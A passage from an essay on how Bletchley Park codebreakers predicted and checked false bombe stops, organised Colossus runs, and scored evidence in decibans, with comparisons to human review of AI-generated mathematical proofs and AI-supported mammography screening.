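| 9 | 19,000 | 720 | 28 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 7,300 | 280 | 11 | 0.42 |
| 11 | 2,700 | 100 | 3.8 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 820 | 31 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| 13 | 200 | 7.7 | 0.30 | <0.01 |
| 14 | 43 | 1.6 | 0.06 | <0.01 |
| 15 | 7.3 | 0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 0.04 | <0.01 | <0.01 |

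The first two figures in the column for no closures are larger than the number of wheel positions because Turing was counting combinations of position and stecker. Several steckers can survive at the same position, although the machine stops there only once.

*From Bombe ‘stops’ to Enigma keys* tests the table with a computer emulation of the bombe. Menu I, the network drawn from ABSTIMMSPRUQYY, has 14 letters and no closure. Menu II also has 14 letters, but M, Z and R form a closure.

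| | Closures | Stops over 60 wheel orders | Stops per wheel order | Turing's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu I | 0 | 2,373 | About 40 | 43 |
| Menu II | 1 | 101 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The menu with a closure produced about 23 times fewer stops, close to the factor of 26 in the formula. One extra link reduced the number of stops people had to examine from more than two thousand to about a hundred.

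Weinbaum found larger errors when he tested only the part of the formula that deals with closures, leaving out the diagonal board. With three closures, the simulated bombe stopped about 30 times in each wheel order, against a prediction of 26. With one closure, it stopped about 17,000 times, against a prediction of 17,576. He explains why counting combinations gives a reasonable estimate of the number of stops. If there are two closures and they scramble the letters at random, about 92% of stops leave exactly one wire dead, so the two counts nearly agree, and they agree more closely with more closures.

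An error of this size would rarely have changed a decision. The codebreakers needed to know whether a menu would give two stops or forty, and the formula was accurate enough for that.

### Refusing a search in advance

To use the table, staff only had to count the letters and closures on a menu, which they could do before running it on a bombe. They normally rejected any menu that would give more than about four stops per wheel order, because checking the stops would take too long.

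Codebreakers could sometimes save a weak menu. If the main part of the menu was likely to give too many stops, the 6812th Signal Security Detachment added a second, unconnected piece of the crib through the diagonal board. Known steckers also helped. When a radio network kept the same plugboard for a second day, the codebreakers already knew which letters had no partner. Each such letter on the menu ruled out 25 of 26 possibilities, the same gain as a closure, so four of them reduced the expected number of stops to about one per wheel order.

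A menu could also be too strong. If it was likely to give less than one stop per wheel order, the detachment left one to three links out of the wiring and marked them as "phantoms". The operator ignored these links, but the person checking the stops used them. The detachment did this partly because staff liked to produce an occasional deliberate stop to make sure the bombe was working, and a very strong menu made this awkward. Leaving links out also gave the checker some evidence that the machine had not used.

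The prediction covered only false stops and did not indicate whether the crib was right. Codebreakers could use it to judge, before running the bombe, how far to trust a stop. With Menu I, any given stop was almost certain to be false.

An overseer of an AI system would also find it useful to know how many wrong candidates to expect among those that pass a check. In principle, this is the number of wrong candidates in the search multiplied by the chance that a wrong one will pass. The codebreakers could calculate it because they knew how many settings there were and because wrong settings behaved almost randomly. An overseer's ability to do the same seems to depend on how closely the AI search meets those two conditions.

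Exact constraint solvers, which are programs that look for values satisfying a fixed list of rules, such as a timetable with no clashes, come closest to the bombe. Suppose a solver is searching a million possible short computer programs for one that reproduces some examples of inputs and outputs, where each output is one of 16 equally likely values. About 3,900 wrong programs would fit two examples by chance, but only about one would fit five. An overseer could reasonably refuse to run the search with two examples and ask for more.

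Wrong programs are harder to rule out than wrong Enigma settings, because a wrong program often does almost the same thing as the right one. An Enigma with a wheel one place out produces gibberish, whereas a program that fails only on negative numbers will pass any number of examples with positive ones. In a search for programs, the calculated figure is therefore best treated as a minimum.

Proof search in a formal language needs no such calculation, because a sound proof checker passes no false proofs, however many the system tries. The remaining risk is a badly worded formal statement. Like a wrong crib, it is a mistake in setting up the search, and counting false passes would not reveal it.

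It is hard to see how anyone could calculate the number of wrong answers that would get through when one model writes free-form answers, such as research plans or arguments, and another judges them. Nobody can list the possible answers, and there is no reason to expect the judge to reject wrong ones at a fixed rate. An overseer could measure how often the judge had been wrong in the past, but that figure might not hold for a new kind of question or for answers tailored to the judge. Capping the number of answers sent to human reviewers would keep their workload manageable, as the limit on stops did at Bletchley Park. But the limit on stops also held down the number of false candidates, whereas reviewers working under a cap would still have no idea how many of their answers were wrong.

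## How staff checked the candidates that survived

Menu I, the ABSTIMMSPRUQYY network, produced 2,373 stops. At most one could be right, and nothing about the stops themselves showed which. *From Bombe ‘stops’ to Enigma keys* describes the checks that led from these stops to the correct setting.

| Stage | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Stops from the bombe | 2,373 |
| Stops with no contradiction among their steckers | 16 |
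| Those that also obeyed the German plugboard rules | 6 |
| First in a ranking of the six | 1, the correct setting |

In wartime the staff would normally have refused such a weak menu. The checks date from the war, although it is unclear how often staff used the last one.

### The checking machine

A stop gave a wheel order, a position for the drums and the stecker of one letter. At the 6812th Signal Security Detachment, the bombe operator passed these details to a checker, who went through the menu link by link to work out the steckers of its other letters. He used a checking machine, which worked like an Enigma without a plugboard. He followed every closure to check that it led back to the stecker he had started with.

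With all the results in one column, he could compare steckers that the bombe's circuits did not connect. If two letters on the menu were each other's partners, the entries confirmed each other. If two letters had the same partner, the stop contained a contradiction.

In Carter's example, a stop implies that H is the stecker of both A and D. If H was on the menu, the bombe's circuits should have detected the conflict, so the machine was probably faulty. The codebreakers called this an illegal contradiction, and the checker reported it to a technician. If H was not on the menu, even a working bombe could not have detected the conflict. This was a legal contradiction, and the checker's main job was to find these.

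Legal contradictions eliminated 2,357 of Menu I's stops. The menu used 14 letters and left out only 12, so a false set of steckers was very likely to give two menu letters the same partner.

The detachment sent stops without contradictions to Hut 6, the Bletchley Park section that broke army and air force Enigma. It also sent stops with a single legal contradiction if one of the letters involved was at the outer end of a branch of the menu, or on a phantom link that the bombe had ignored. Its instructions noted that such a stop could still be correct, presumably because one wrong letter in the crib or the intercepted text could produce a false stecker at the end of a branch and leave the others intact. This gave Hut 6 more stops to examine, but made it less likely that a single bad letter would cause the right one to be rejected.

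The 16 stops that survived on Menu I all had consistent steckers. The codebreakers called such stops "stories". Each story would correctly decipher the crib letters on the menu, so the staff needed other evidence to choose between them. They began with the German rules for plugboards, which required exactly ten pairs and did not allow neighbouring letters to be paired. Ten of the stories broke these rules.

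Applying a rule at this stage seems safer than wiring it into the bombe. If none of the six remaining stories worked, the staff could go back to the ten they had rejected, whereas the bombe kept no record of the settings it passed over.

A few bombes of a more advanced type, known as Jumbos, took over the search for legal contradictions. They stopped only for stories, so on Menu I a Jumbo would have stopped 16 times. This saved a great deal of hand checking, but a machine that rejected every legal contradiction would also have rejected the doubtful stops that the detachment deliberately sent on. Short cribs also remained a problem, because even a Jumbo could produce more stories than the staff had time to investigate if a menu had 11 letters or fewer.

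### Choosing which story to test first

To investigate a story, staff guessed the missing steckers and looked for German in the rest of the message, which was slow, skilled work. Two papers in the Bletchley Park archives show that the codebreakers looked for a quick way to estimate, from the steckers alone, how likely a story was to be correct. Carter reconstructs the calculation.

Suppose a story gives *s* unpaired letters and *r* pairs. The number of complete plugboards that contain them is

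M(*s*, *r*) = (26 − *s* − 2*r*)! / [(6 − *s*)! × 2¹⁰⁻ʳ × (10 − *r*)!]

Before anyone compares the story with the crib, the chance that its position and steckers are all correct is M(*s*, *r*) divided by *N* × 26³, where *N* is the 151 trillion possible plugboards and 26³ the number of wheel positions. A correct story is certain to decipher the crib. A wrong one has about a 1 in 25 chance of giving the right letter at each link, because Enigma never enciphers a letter as itself. For a menu with *L* links, the odds that the story is correct are therefore

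odds = M(*s*, *r*) × 25ᴸ / (*N* × 26³)

The menu had 13 links. Story (a) had two unpaired letters and eight pairs, leaving eight letters to place. Four of these had to be unpaired and the other four had to form two pairs, which is possible in 210 ways. The formula then gives odds of about 118. The same arithmetic gives much lower figures for the other stories.

| Story | Unpaired letters (*s*) | Pairs (*r*) | M(*s*, *r*) | Odds from the formula | Score on the wartime scale |
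|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 2 | 8 | 210 | 118 | 10 |
| (b) | 2 | 9 | 15 | 8.4 | 5 |
| (c) | 4 | 9 | 6 | 3.4 | 3 |
| (d) | 4 | 9 | 6 | 3.4 | 3 |
| (e) | 3 | 9 | 10 | 5.6 | 4 |
| (f) | 5 | 8 | 15 | 8.4 | 5 |

The wartime scale was logarithmic, with five points for each factor of ten. The odds are useful only for comparing stories, because they assume that the crib, the wheel order and the guess about the turnover are all correct. If the right setting was among the six, the odds give about an 80% chance that it was story (a), which turned out to be correct.

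Story (a) scored highest because it specified the fewest letters, 18 out of 26. In four of its pairs, both letters were on the menu and so confirmed each other. The other stories had one to three such pairs. At a wrong setting, each confirmation is a coincidence, so a story with several is more likely to be right. The detachment's checkers already counted the confirmations and unpaired letters for every stop. Those two counts and the number of letters on the menu were enough to work out the score.

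If there were only a few stories, the staff could use the scores to decide which to investigate first. A poor ranking would then delay them but not make them miss the key. If there were many stories, they could discard the low scorers without investigating them, but they risked discarding the right one. One wartime paper has a table of scores for this purpose and mentions an "Analyser", an electrical device meant to display the score at each stop of an advanced bombe. Carter could not establish how much the codebreakers used the table or the device.

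### The limit of four stops

The usual limit of about four stops per wheel order was based on how fast people could work. According to a slip pinned into the American crews' operating instructions, this was the most one man could comfortably check. Such a run took 15 to 20 minutes. If a menu gave more stops, the crew were to telephone the controller at Bletchley Park and ask for extra links.

At four stops per wheel order, all 60 wheel orders could produce up to 240 stops. A bombe testing three wheel orders at once could produce a dozen per run, or about one every minute and a half. Menu I would have produced ten times as many. Even at two minutes a stop, one person would have needed about 79 hours to check all the stops from Menu I, and the Germans would have changed the key three times by then.

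The number of checkers and how fast they worked determined how strict the bombe's test had to be, and therefore which cribs the codebreakers could use. A menu with no closures, for example, normally needed at least 16 letters. A bombe could run a weaker menu, and the right setting was just as likely to be among the stops, but the staff could not have found it in time.

Some of the cribs that the staff refused must have been correct. If they had no better crib for that day's traffic, they lost the key, because the candidate that would have given it to them never appeared in a list of stops.

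### Dividing the work at Colossus

A low score on Colossus made a setting unlikely but did not rule it out, so a sixth run on a message might succeed after five had failed. The staff had to decide when to stop trying.

*General Report on Tunny* (Michie and Good, 2001), which transcribes part of the same 1945 report as Good and colleagues, describes how the Colossus section organised this work. Staff called the section the Newmanry, after Max Newman. It started in 1943 with one cryptographer, two engineers and 16 members of the Women's Royal Naval Service (Wrens) in a single room, and by May 1945 it had 26 cryptographers, 28 engineers and 273 Wrens. In the last week of March 1945, it found the chi wheel settings for 358 messages.

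Each shift eventually had seven cryptographers. A duty officer was in charge of finding wheel settings, and a "wheel-man" of finding new wheel patterns. One cryptographer looked after cribs, and the other four supervised work on the Colossus machines. There were also 67 Wrens, 20 of whom operated the machines. Almost all the Wrens in the section were between 17 and 20 when they joined, and none had studied mathematics at university. They had up to two weeks' training.

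In June 1943, when the section had only one machine, the cryptographers treated every message as a research problem and ordered each run separately. Colossus was so fast that somebody had to make decisions beside the machine, so the section appointed a "Colossus man". As more machines arrived, the Wrens increasingly worked without him. By November 1944 they were wasting a lot of time, because some did too many runs and others did so few that the duty officer had to order more.

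The section responded by standardising the runs in schedules it called "trees". The operator began with a run on the first two chi wheels. If the result was promising, she tried a fixed series of runs for the other wheels until one gave a setting that met the section's standard for "certain" or "good". The last wheel had to be "certain". If every run failed, she was to abandon the message. The section had different trees for different kinds of German text and for different controls on the psi wheels. Operators could depart from a tree only after consulting the Colossus man. Michie and Good say that these rules had "a remarkably good effect", and that staff interpreted them more and more liberally.

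For a run on two wheels, operators set Colossus to hide any score less than 2.5 standard deviations above the average expected by chance. Chance alone would put about eight of the 1,271 settings for the first two wheels above that threshold. For a run on one wheel, the threshold was one standard deviation, which would let through about four to seven wrong settings. Whether or not by design, these thresholds kept the lists about as short as those bombe checkers could manage.

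When the operator had finished, the results went to the duty officer. If all the wheels were set, he could order a full decipherment. If only the chi wheels were set, he could order a copy of the message with their effect removed, for the hand codebreakers to work on. He could also order further runs or abandon the message. He often calculated a run's likely score before deciding whether it was worth the machine time. He gave priority to runs that he strongly expected to succeed. He ordered others only because too little work had been done on the message to justify abandoning it.

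A low score did not always mean a wrong setting. Good and colleagues print the record of a 6,020-letter message whose best score for the first two wheels was 3.7 standard deviations, too low to count as "good". The operator recounted the message in sections and found that the agreement disappeared after about 4,500 letters, probably because the intercept station had missed or added a letter there. On the first 4,500 letters, the same setting scored 4.1, which was high enough to continue. She then skipped a count that would have suggested a much stronger next run, but still found all five chi wheels.

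A single letter missing from the middle of a tape would almost certainly stop a message from being solved, so for a long time the section checked every tape that had failed against the original record of the message. Its staff generally believed that incorrect tapes were largely to blame for their poor early results. They might not have discovered this if they had assumed that every failed message was too difficult.

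### Abandoning and "flogging"

To "flog" a message was to try everything that might help to solve it. Good and colleagues write that staff did this because the message was important, because there was no other work, or because the person in charge wanted to show off to the duty officer or the Wrens.

Flogging could involve starting with different pairs of wheels or testing parts of the message separately. A run on three wheels at once took about ten hours, and a complete run on four took too long to be practical. As a compromise, operators could take every setting that had scored more than two standard deviations on the first run and test two more wheels with each. At that threshold, about 29 wrong settings would pass by chance instead of eight. This sometimes worked, but it was laborious, and the final result needed much stronger evidence because the operator had tried so many combinations.

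Intelligence staff in Hut 3, who handled the army and air force messages, could mark urgent messages Z, ZZ or ZZZ. For ZZZ, the section did every possible run, including those on four wheels, then ordered a fresh copy of the tape and did them all again. It also ordered a fresh copy and returned to a message it had abandoned if someone outside the section asked for it.

The section also recorded how long it spent on failed attempts. In late 1944, when it was trying to recover wheel patterns for a high-priority group of messages, it gave up on these after an average of 21 hours. By the spring of 1945, with more machines and staff, the average had fallen to 12 hours.

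### Sorting AI answers to open mathematical problems

Google DeepMind faced a similar shortage of human attention when it used AI on problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) covers 700 problems that an online database listed as open. An AI system produced answers and checked them in ordinary mathematical language, which left 212 that might be correct. People then shortlisted 27 of these for closer examination.

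| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but did not answer the intended question | 50 |
| Correct, and answered the intended question | 13 |

In about two-thirds of the answers that people could grade, the AI checker had accepted wrong mathematics. Another quarter were correct but did not answer the question the problem was meant to ask. For example, a strengthened version of problem 75 asks whether a certain kind of infinite network exists. The database had left out a condition on the number of points in the network, and the system answered the question without that condition. Feng and colleagues also had to repair an invalid step in the proof by adding an assumption, and found that a 1982 paper already contained most of the argument.

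The 13 useful answers also had to be checked for earlier solutions. Four or five seemed to be new (the abstract and the detailed results give different counts), and the rest were already in the literature. In a revised version of the paper, Feng and colleagues reclassified one more of the new answers as a rediscovery. They concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

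These answers were much better candidates than the stops from a bombe. About one in 16 of the 212 answers was useful, whereas a menu at the four-stop limit could give 240 stops, at most one of them right. But a checker could deal with a stop in minutes by following a fixed procedure, while an answer to an Erdős problem needed a mathematician to understand the proof, work out what Erdős had meant and search the literature. Overseers who want a limit like the one on stops would probably do better to set it in hours of expert time than in numbers of candidates.

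If the system had written its proofs in a formal language, a proof checker could have rejected the 137 flawed answers before anybody read them. But it would have passed the 50 that answered the wrong question if the formal statements had the same faults as the originals. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) instead uses problems whose answers a program can test directly. This saves human effort but excludes any problem for which nobody can write such a test.

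The proportion of flawed answers is also probably out of date. The same work notes that later OpenAI models have solved many Erdős problems. In May 2026 one of the company's models disproved a conjecture from 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), the Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the result without hesitation for the leading journal in mathematics. Better models should produce fewer flawed proofs, but they may also produce many more correct ones, and someone still has to decide which of those matter.

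### Reading mammograms once or twice

Breast cancer screening rations attention differently. In the standard system in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared this with a system in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each examination and helped them detect cancers. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one system or the other.

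| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI found more of the cancers without raising more false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in their reading work, the cancer news site ecancer reported in January 2026. The difference in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, because the data are compatible with a rate anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher with AI. The upper limit was just within the 20% margin that the researchers had set in advance for calling the new system no worse.

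Even an examination that the AI rated as low risk went to one radiologist, so if the rating was too low, the woman missed a second reading but still had the first. The bombe checkers and the Erdős study, by contrast, used their filters to decide what people would never look at. It is not clear how much of the improvement came from sharing out the readings differently, because the AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers, and the trial tested both changes together.

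Gommers and colleagues could also count what both systems had missed, because they followed the women for up to two years and recorded the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. The codebreakers had no check as good. If a checker threw away the right stop, the remaining stops produced no German. A wrong crib had the same result, so the staff could easily have blamed the crib and looked for another.

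The consequences of such a mistake varied. An abandoned Tunny message was often one of many from the same day, and the section could return to it. If staff missed the right stop on a bombe, they could lose a whole day's traffic on a network. If the AI checker rejected a correct answer to an Erdős problem, it would probably do little harm, since another model could try the problem again. But a woman whose cancer goes undetected may lose her best chance of treatment.

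An overseer who cannot wait for missed candidates to be discovered later could have people check a random sample of the rejects, but this works badly when good candidates are rare. Suppose the AI checker had wrongly rejected correct answers to five of the 488 Erdős problems that did not get through its check. Mathematicians reviewing a random 50 of the 488 would have only about a 42% chance of finding even one of the five.

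## How evidence was scored in decibans

Staff scored bombe stories with a method that several sections at Bletchley Park used. Codebreakers often had to judge a candidate on many small pieces of evidence, none of them conclusive. Turing explained how to score each piece, and he and his colleagues drew up tables so that people with no training in probability could add the scores.

### The factor principle

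Turing begins by asking how likely it is that a man who died in bed died of heart failure. He supposes that one man in five dies of heart failure, and that two-thirds of those men die in bed, compared with a quarter of men who die of other causes. He admits that his facts are "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate".

Out of 300 deaths, 60 would be from heart failure, and 40 of those men would die in bed. Of the other 240 men, 60 would die in bed. The dead man is one of these 100, so the odds of heart failure are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Before anyone knew where he died, the odds were 60 to 240, or 1 to 4. The news about the bed multiplied them by 8/3, which is 2/3 divided by 1/4. The general rule is:

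odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if the theory is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The proof is the same head count with letters in place of numbers. If a theory is true in a share *p* of *N* cases, the evidence appears in *N* × *p* × P(evidence if true) cases where the theory is true and *N* × (1 − *p*) × P(evidence if false) cases where it is false. Dividing the first count by the second cancels *N* and gives the rule. Turing called the rule the factor principle and the ratio in brackets the factor. Statisticians call them Bayes' theorem and the Bayes factor.

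Turing sometimes had to multiply thousands of factors. Adding the logarithms of numbers has the same effect as multiplying the numbers, so he gave each piece of evidence a score of ten times the base-10 logarithm of its factor. The unit was the deciban, named after Banbury, the town where the sheets for the naval work described below were printed. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26, three roughly double them, and ten multiply them by ten. Evidence against a theory has a negative score.

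Turing then adds two more facts about the dead man.

| Evidence | Probability if heart failure | Probability if another cause | Factor | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.67 | 4.3 |
| Father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Bedroom on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 10.0 |
| All three | | | 64 | 18.1 |

The starting odds of 1 to 4 equal −6 decibans. The total is 18.1 − 6 = 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

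### One column of a cipher

Turing next applied the method to a Vigenère cipher, which moves each letter along the alphabet by an amount set by a repeating key word. His key had ten letters, so when he wrote the message in rows of ten, every letter in a column had moved by the same amount. The first column was DRXTTPBWT. Any of the 26 possible key letters could have produced it, with A leaving the text unchanged, B moving it one place, and so on.

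Turing took his letter frequencies from a count of 1,000 letters of English. E made up 11.6% of the text, whereas a wrong key would produce an E only about one time in 26. The factor for an E is therefore 26 × 0.116, or about 3, which he entered in his table as 10 half-decibans. A Q, at 0.2% of the text, scored −26. Using half-decibans let staff work in whole numbers without losing much accuracy.

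| Key | The column decodes to | Scores in half-decibans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | CQWSSOAVS | C −5, Q −26, W −5, three S's 17, O 5, A 7, V −10 | −17 |
| P | OCIEEAMHE | O 5, C −5, I 6, three E's 29, A 7, M −1, H 2 | 43 |

A score of 43 half-decibans multiplies the odds by about 141, so the odds went from 25 to 1 against P to about 5 to 1 for it. Those odds compare P with the other 25 keys combined. None of the others scored above 8, so P was at least 56 times as likely as any one of them. The best key for the second column was less certain, but the two deciphered columns side by side gave pairs such as OW, CO and IT, which supported both keys. The deciphered message was a complaint that war conditions had made it impossible to import calculating machines.

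Turing noted that the combined result for all 26 keys is also evidence about the assumptions behind the search, such as the type of cipher and the length of the key. If every key scores badly, the codebreaker has reason to doubt those assumptions.

A quick score could also show whether a slow test was worth starting. Turing describes a cipher that moved each letter by the sum of three numbers from 0 to 9. Middling totals such as 13 are much more common than very small or large ones, so a correct crib should mostly imply middling shifts. He tried the crib AMBASSADOR on two cipher texts, starting each time from odds of 2 to 1 against. On random letters it scored −33 half-decibans, which made the odds about 89 to 1 against (the typeset edition has 98, apparently with the digits swapped). On a genuine encipherment it scored 15 half-decibans, which made the odds nearly 3 to 1 in its favour. Scoring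 a crib took about a minute, far less than trying to solve the message with it.

### Banburismus

The method was most important against naval Enigma, which Turing's section, Hut 8, handled. In June 1941 Bletchley Park had five bombes, and usually only one was free for naval work. Erskine (2008), in *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park*, calculates that one bombe would have needed almost seven days to run all 336 naval wheel orders. Banburismus was a way to identify the right-hand and middle wheels by hand before running the bombe.

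Banburismus relied on how the German navy told the receiver where to set the wheels for each message. Copeland explains in *Enigma* that the sender disguised the three letters of the starting position twice, first on the Enigma and then by hand with tables that replaced pairs of letters. For the Enigma step, every operator on the network used the same base position that day. Once Hut 8 had captured or reconstructed the tables, it could undo the hand step. The starting positions were still secret, but a given letter in a given place stood for the same wheel position in all of that day's messages. Two messages marked WEE and WEP, for example, started with the left and middle wheels in the same positions and the right-hand wheel up to 25 places apart.

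Suppose WEP started eight places behind WEE. After eight letters, its wheels would reach the position where WEE began, and from then on the two machines would encipher letters identically. Wherever the two German texts had the same letter, the cipher texts would also match. For naval German, cipher letters matched about once in 17 at the correct alignment, compared with once in 26 at a wrong one.

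Staff punched each message into a long sheet printed with up to 250 vertical alphabets, one hole per alphabet. They slid one sheet over another against a light, up to 25 places in each direction. Light came through wherever the letters matched. Sale notes in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* that punching the sheets took longer than comparing the texts by eye but was much more accurate.

*Bayes at Bletchley Park* (Simpson, 2010) reconstructs the scoring. Simpson was a wartime codebreaker, although he worked on Japanese codes. Each match multiplies the odds that an alignment is correct by 26/17, or 1.53, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.979. In his example, two messages overlap by 32 letters and seven of them match. Multiplying seven factors of 1.53 by 25 of 0.979 gives 11.5, or 21 half-decibans. There were 50 possible alignments, so the odds started at 1 to 49 and rose to about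 1 to 4.3. The alignment was still probably wrong, even though seven matches is nearly six times the number expected by chance.

Single letters were usually even weaker evidence. With Simpson's factors, each letter of overlap at the right alignment adds only 0.02 decibans on average, so raising the odds from 1 to 49 up to evens would take about 800 letters. Messages averaged about 150 letters. Hut 8 therefore had to compare many pairs of messages and look for stronger signs, especially several matches in a row, which often meant that both texts contained the same German word.

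*Home Waters Enigma* (1943), a US Navy officer's report republished on the Crypto Cellar Research website, follows the work on the messages of 28 May 1943. Punched-card machines searched the day's traffic for repeated groups of letters, using about 75,000 cards for 500 messages. Staff scored the four-letter repeats by a separate method called "Resources of Modern Science". Two of these repeats scored 29 and 57 half-decibans. The officer subtracted 27 from each score to account for starting odds of about 1 to 26 (28 would have been more exact). This left the odds that the alignment was correct slightly better than even for the first repeat and about 30 to 1 in favor for the second.

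Each reliable alignment gave the distance between two letters in the alphabet that the Enigma produced at the base position. Staff joined these distances into chains. In a demonstration with test messages, Sale obtains R.K...L.O.I.Z.E.W.D.C, where each dot is an unknown letter. (His printed chain reverses W and D, but his list of distances gives this order.) The codebreaker slides the chain under an ordinary alphabet. Enigma swapped letters in pairs and never left a letter unchanged, so only one of the 26 positions, with R under U, avoids a contradiction. There O falls under C and C under O, and the chain confirms two other pairs in the same way.

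Staff could also identify the right-hand wheel from this position. Messages would line up like this only if the middle wheel had not moved between their starting positions, so there could be no turnover from U round to O. Wheels I to V each had a turnover at a different letter, and wheels VI to VIII all had turnovers at the same two letters. Only wheel I had no turnover in that range. Staff then looked for the middle wheel by comparing messages whose indicators shared only the first letter.

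On the Mediterranean network, staff found the starting letters by other means and could compare the wheels directly. Crypto Cellar Research's *Mediterranean Enigma* (1943) describes two messages that began 57 letters apart if the right-hand wheel was IV, but 83 apart if it was I, II, III or V. At 57 there were 14 matches in 195 letters, and at 83 there were only 6 in 169. With Simpson's factors, this evidence scores about 13 decibans, making wheel IV about 20 times as likely as any of those four. Wheel IV was correct. Staff kept a second choice ready in case the first failed on the bombe.

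Erskine, citing histories of Hut 8 by two of its members, Hugh Alexander and Patrick Mahon, writes that Banburismus cut the 336 wheel orders to between three and 60. At about 50 runs a day, a single bombe could test three in an hour and a half, and 60 in 29 hours. The scoring may not account for all of this reduction, because habits in the German key sheets also ruled out wheel orders. Sale says that on naval Enigma these habits could sometimes leave only ten or 20.

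Banburismus needed about 400 messages a day to work well, and it was slow to get started. Hugh Foss first succeeded with it in November 1940, after months of work on messages from 8 May. Erskine records that the first bombe menu made this way gave 256 stops, all of them wrong. The bombe staff then asked a junior codebreaker what he was trying to do, and fitted a special circuit that produced a good stop. Hut 8 gave up the method in September 1943, when there were enough bombes to run all 336 wheel orders.

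### Scores that anyone could add

Simpson's team used the same arithmetic on JN 25, the main Japanese naval code. The Japanese replaced each word with a five-digit number from a codebook, then added another number from a printed table. The codebreakers guessed the added number, subtracted it from several messages and looked at the resulting code numbers, some of which they had already confirmed in earlier messages.

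Genuine code numbers had digits that added up to a multiple of three, so a wrong guess that passed this test would produce any particular code number about three times in 100,000. A right guess would produce the common code numbers much more often. The mathematicians converted the factors to two-digit scores and printed them in a book. Civilian staff and Wrens looked up each number, added the scores and compared the total with a pass mark. They gave unfamiliar numbers a score of zero, although strictly these were slight evidence against the guess.

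The team set the pass mark by experience, balancing speed against the number of errors, and sent doubtful cases for closer study. Simpson recalls that people with sharp eyes and good memories often noticed things that did not show up in the arithmetic.

### What the scores depended on

To trust a total, the codebreakers needed reasonable starting odds, accurate frequencies for both right and wrong candidates, and independent pieces of evidence.

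In Simpson's example, Hut 8 used a match rate of one in 17, but letters in ordinary German match about once in 13.1. Using the ordinary German rate would have raised the factor for the seven matches from 11.5 to about 44, making a doubtful alignment look almost like an even chance. German dummy messages caused a similar problem because they turned into strings of consonants after 30 to 60 letters of real text. Hut 8 estimated the chance that each message was a dummy and used tables with lower scores for suspected dummies.

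Independence means that one piece of evidence does not make another more or less likely once we know whether the theory is true. If everyone with a ground-floor bedroom died in bed, whatever the cause, dying in bed would add no further evidence, and the odds in Turing's example would be 6 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. Turing admitted that treating the letters of a column as independent was not quite correct, but he considered it "a useful approximation".

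Counting the same evidence twice is worse because it squares the factor. Counting the ground-floor bedroom twice would make the odds 160 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. Counting the four-letter repeat that scored 57 half-decibans twice would make them about 22,000 to 1 instead of about 30 to 1. This was a risk in Hut 8 because staff entered every pair of messages on two score sheets, one for each message. According to Crypto Cellar Research, staff left out the duplicates when they added up the sheets to compare two possible alphabets. The winning alphabet scored 146 half-decibans, a factor of about 20 million, and the losing one scored −370.

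### Scoring an AI system's results

Some uses of AI already provide the frequencies that the method needs. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, which followed tens of thousands of women, radiologists using AI flagged 80.5% of women with cancer and 1.5% of women without it. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of cancer by about 54, or 17 decibans. Screening missed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women, which implies about eight cancers per 1,000 in all and a starting score of −21 decibans. Adding the 17 decibans for a flag gives about −4, so roughly three in ten of the women flagged had cancer.

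Scoring a mathematical proof from an AI system would involve more guesswork. In Google DeepMind's study of Erdős problems, 63 of the 200 answers that people could grade were mathematically correct, which gives starting odds of 63 to 137. The other figures below are invented to illustrate a running score.

| Evidence | Probability if correct | Probability if flawed | Decibans | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
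| Starting odds | | | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| A second AI checker accepts the proof | 90% | 30% | +4.8 | +1.4 |
| Small cases reveal no counterexample | 100% | 50% | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| A mathematician cannot follow one step | 20% | 60% | −4.8 | −0.4 |

The final odds on the proof are slightly worse than even. A record like this would make it harder to forget the mathematician's objection after two encouraging checks. But anyone who ran the second checker again and added another 4.8 decibans would get odds of nearly 3 to 1 in the proof's favor, even if the new run only repeated the previous one.

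Measuring the real rates would take a lot of work. Suppose the second checker wrongly accepted six of 20 flawed proofs in a trial. Its true error rate could reasonably be from 12% to 54%, so its approval could be worth from 2 to 9 decibans. The trial would also have to use proofs that the first checker had accepted, because the second checker would see only these and might well miss the same flaws.

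### Watching a score as it grows

I. J. Good, who worked in Hut 8 and later helped compile the report on Tunny, called the logarithm of the factor the "weight of evidence" and made it a major part of his later work in statistics. He credited Turing with a result useful for monitoring, that the average factor in favour of a false theory is exactly 1. In the naval example, one letter in 26 matches at a wrong alignment, with a factor of 26/17. The other 25 each have a factor of (16 × 26)/(17 × 25), so the average is 1/17 + 16/17 = 1.

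The factor in favour of a false theory averages 1. If it reached 100, which is 20 decibans, more than 1% of the time, those cases alone would push the average above 1. A false theory therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 20 decibans, even if someone checks the score after every new piece of evidence and stops as soon as it gets there. When many candidates are tested, some false ones will still reach 20.

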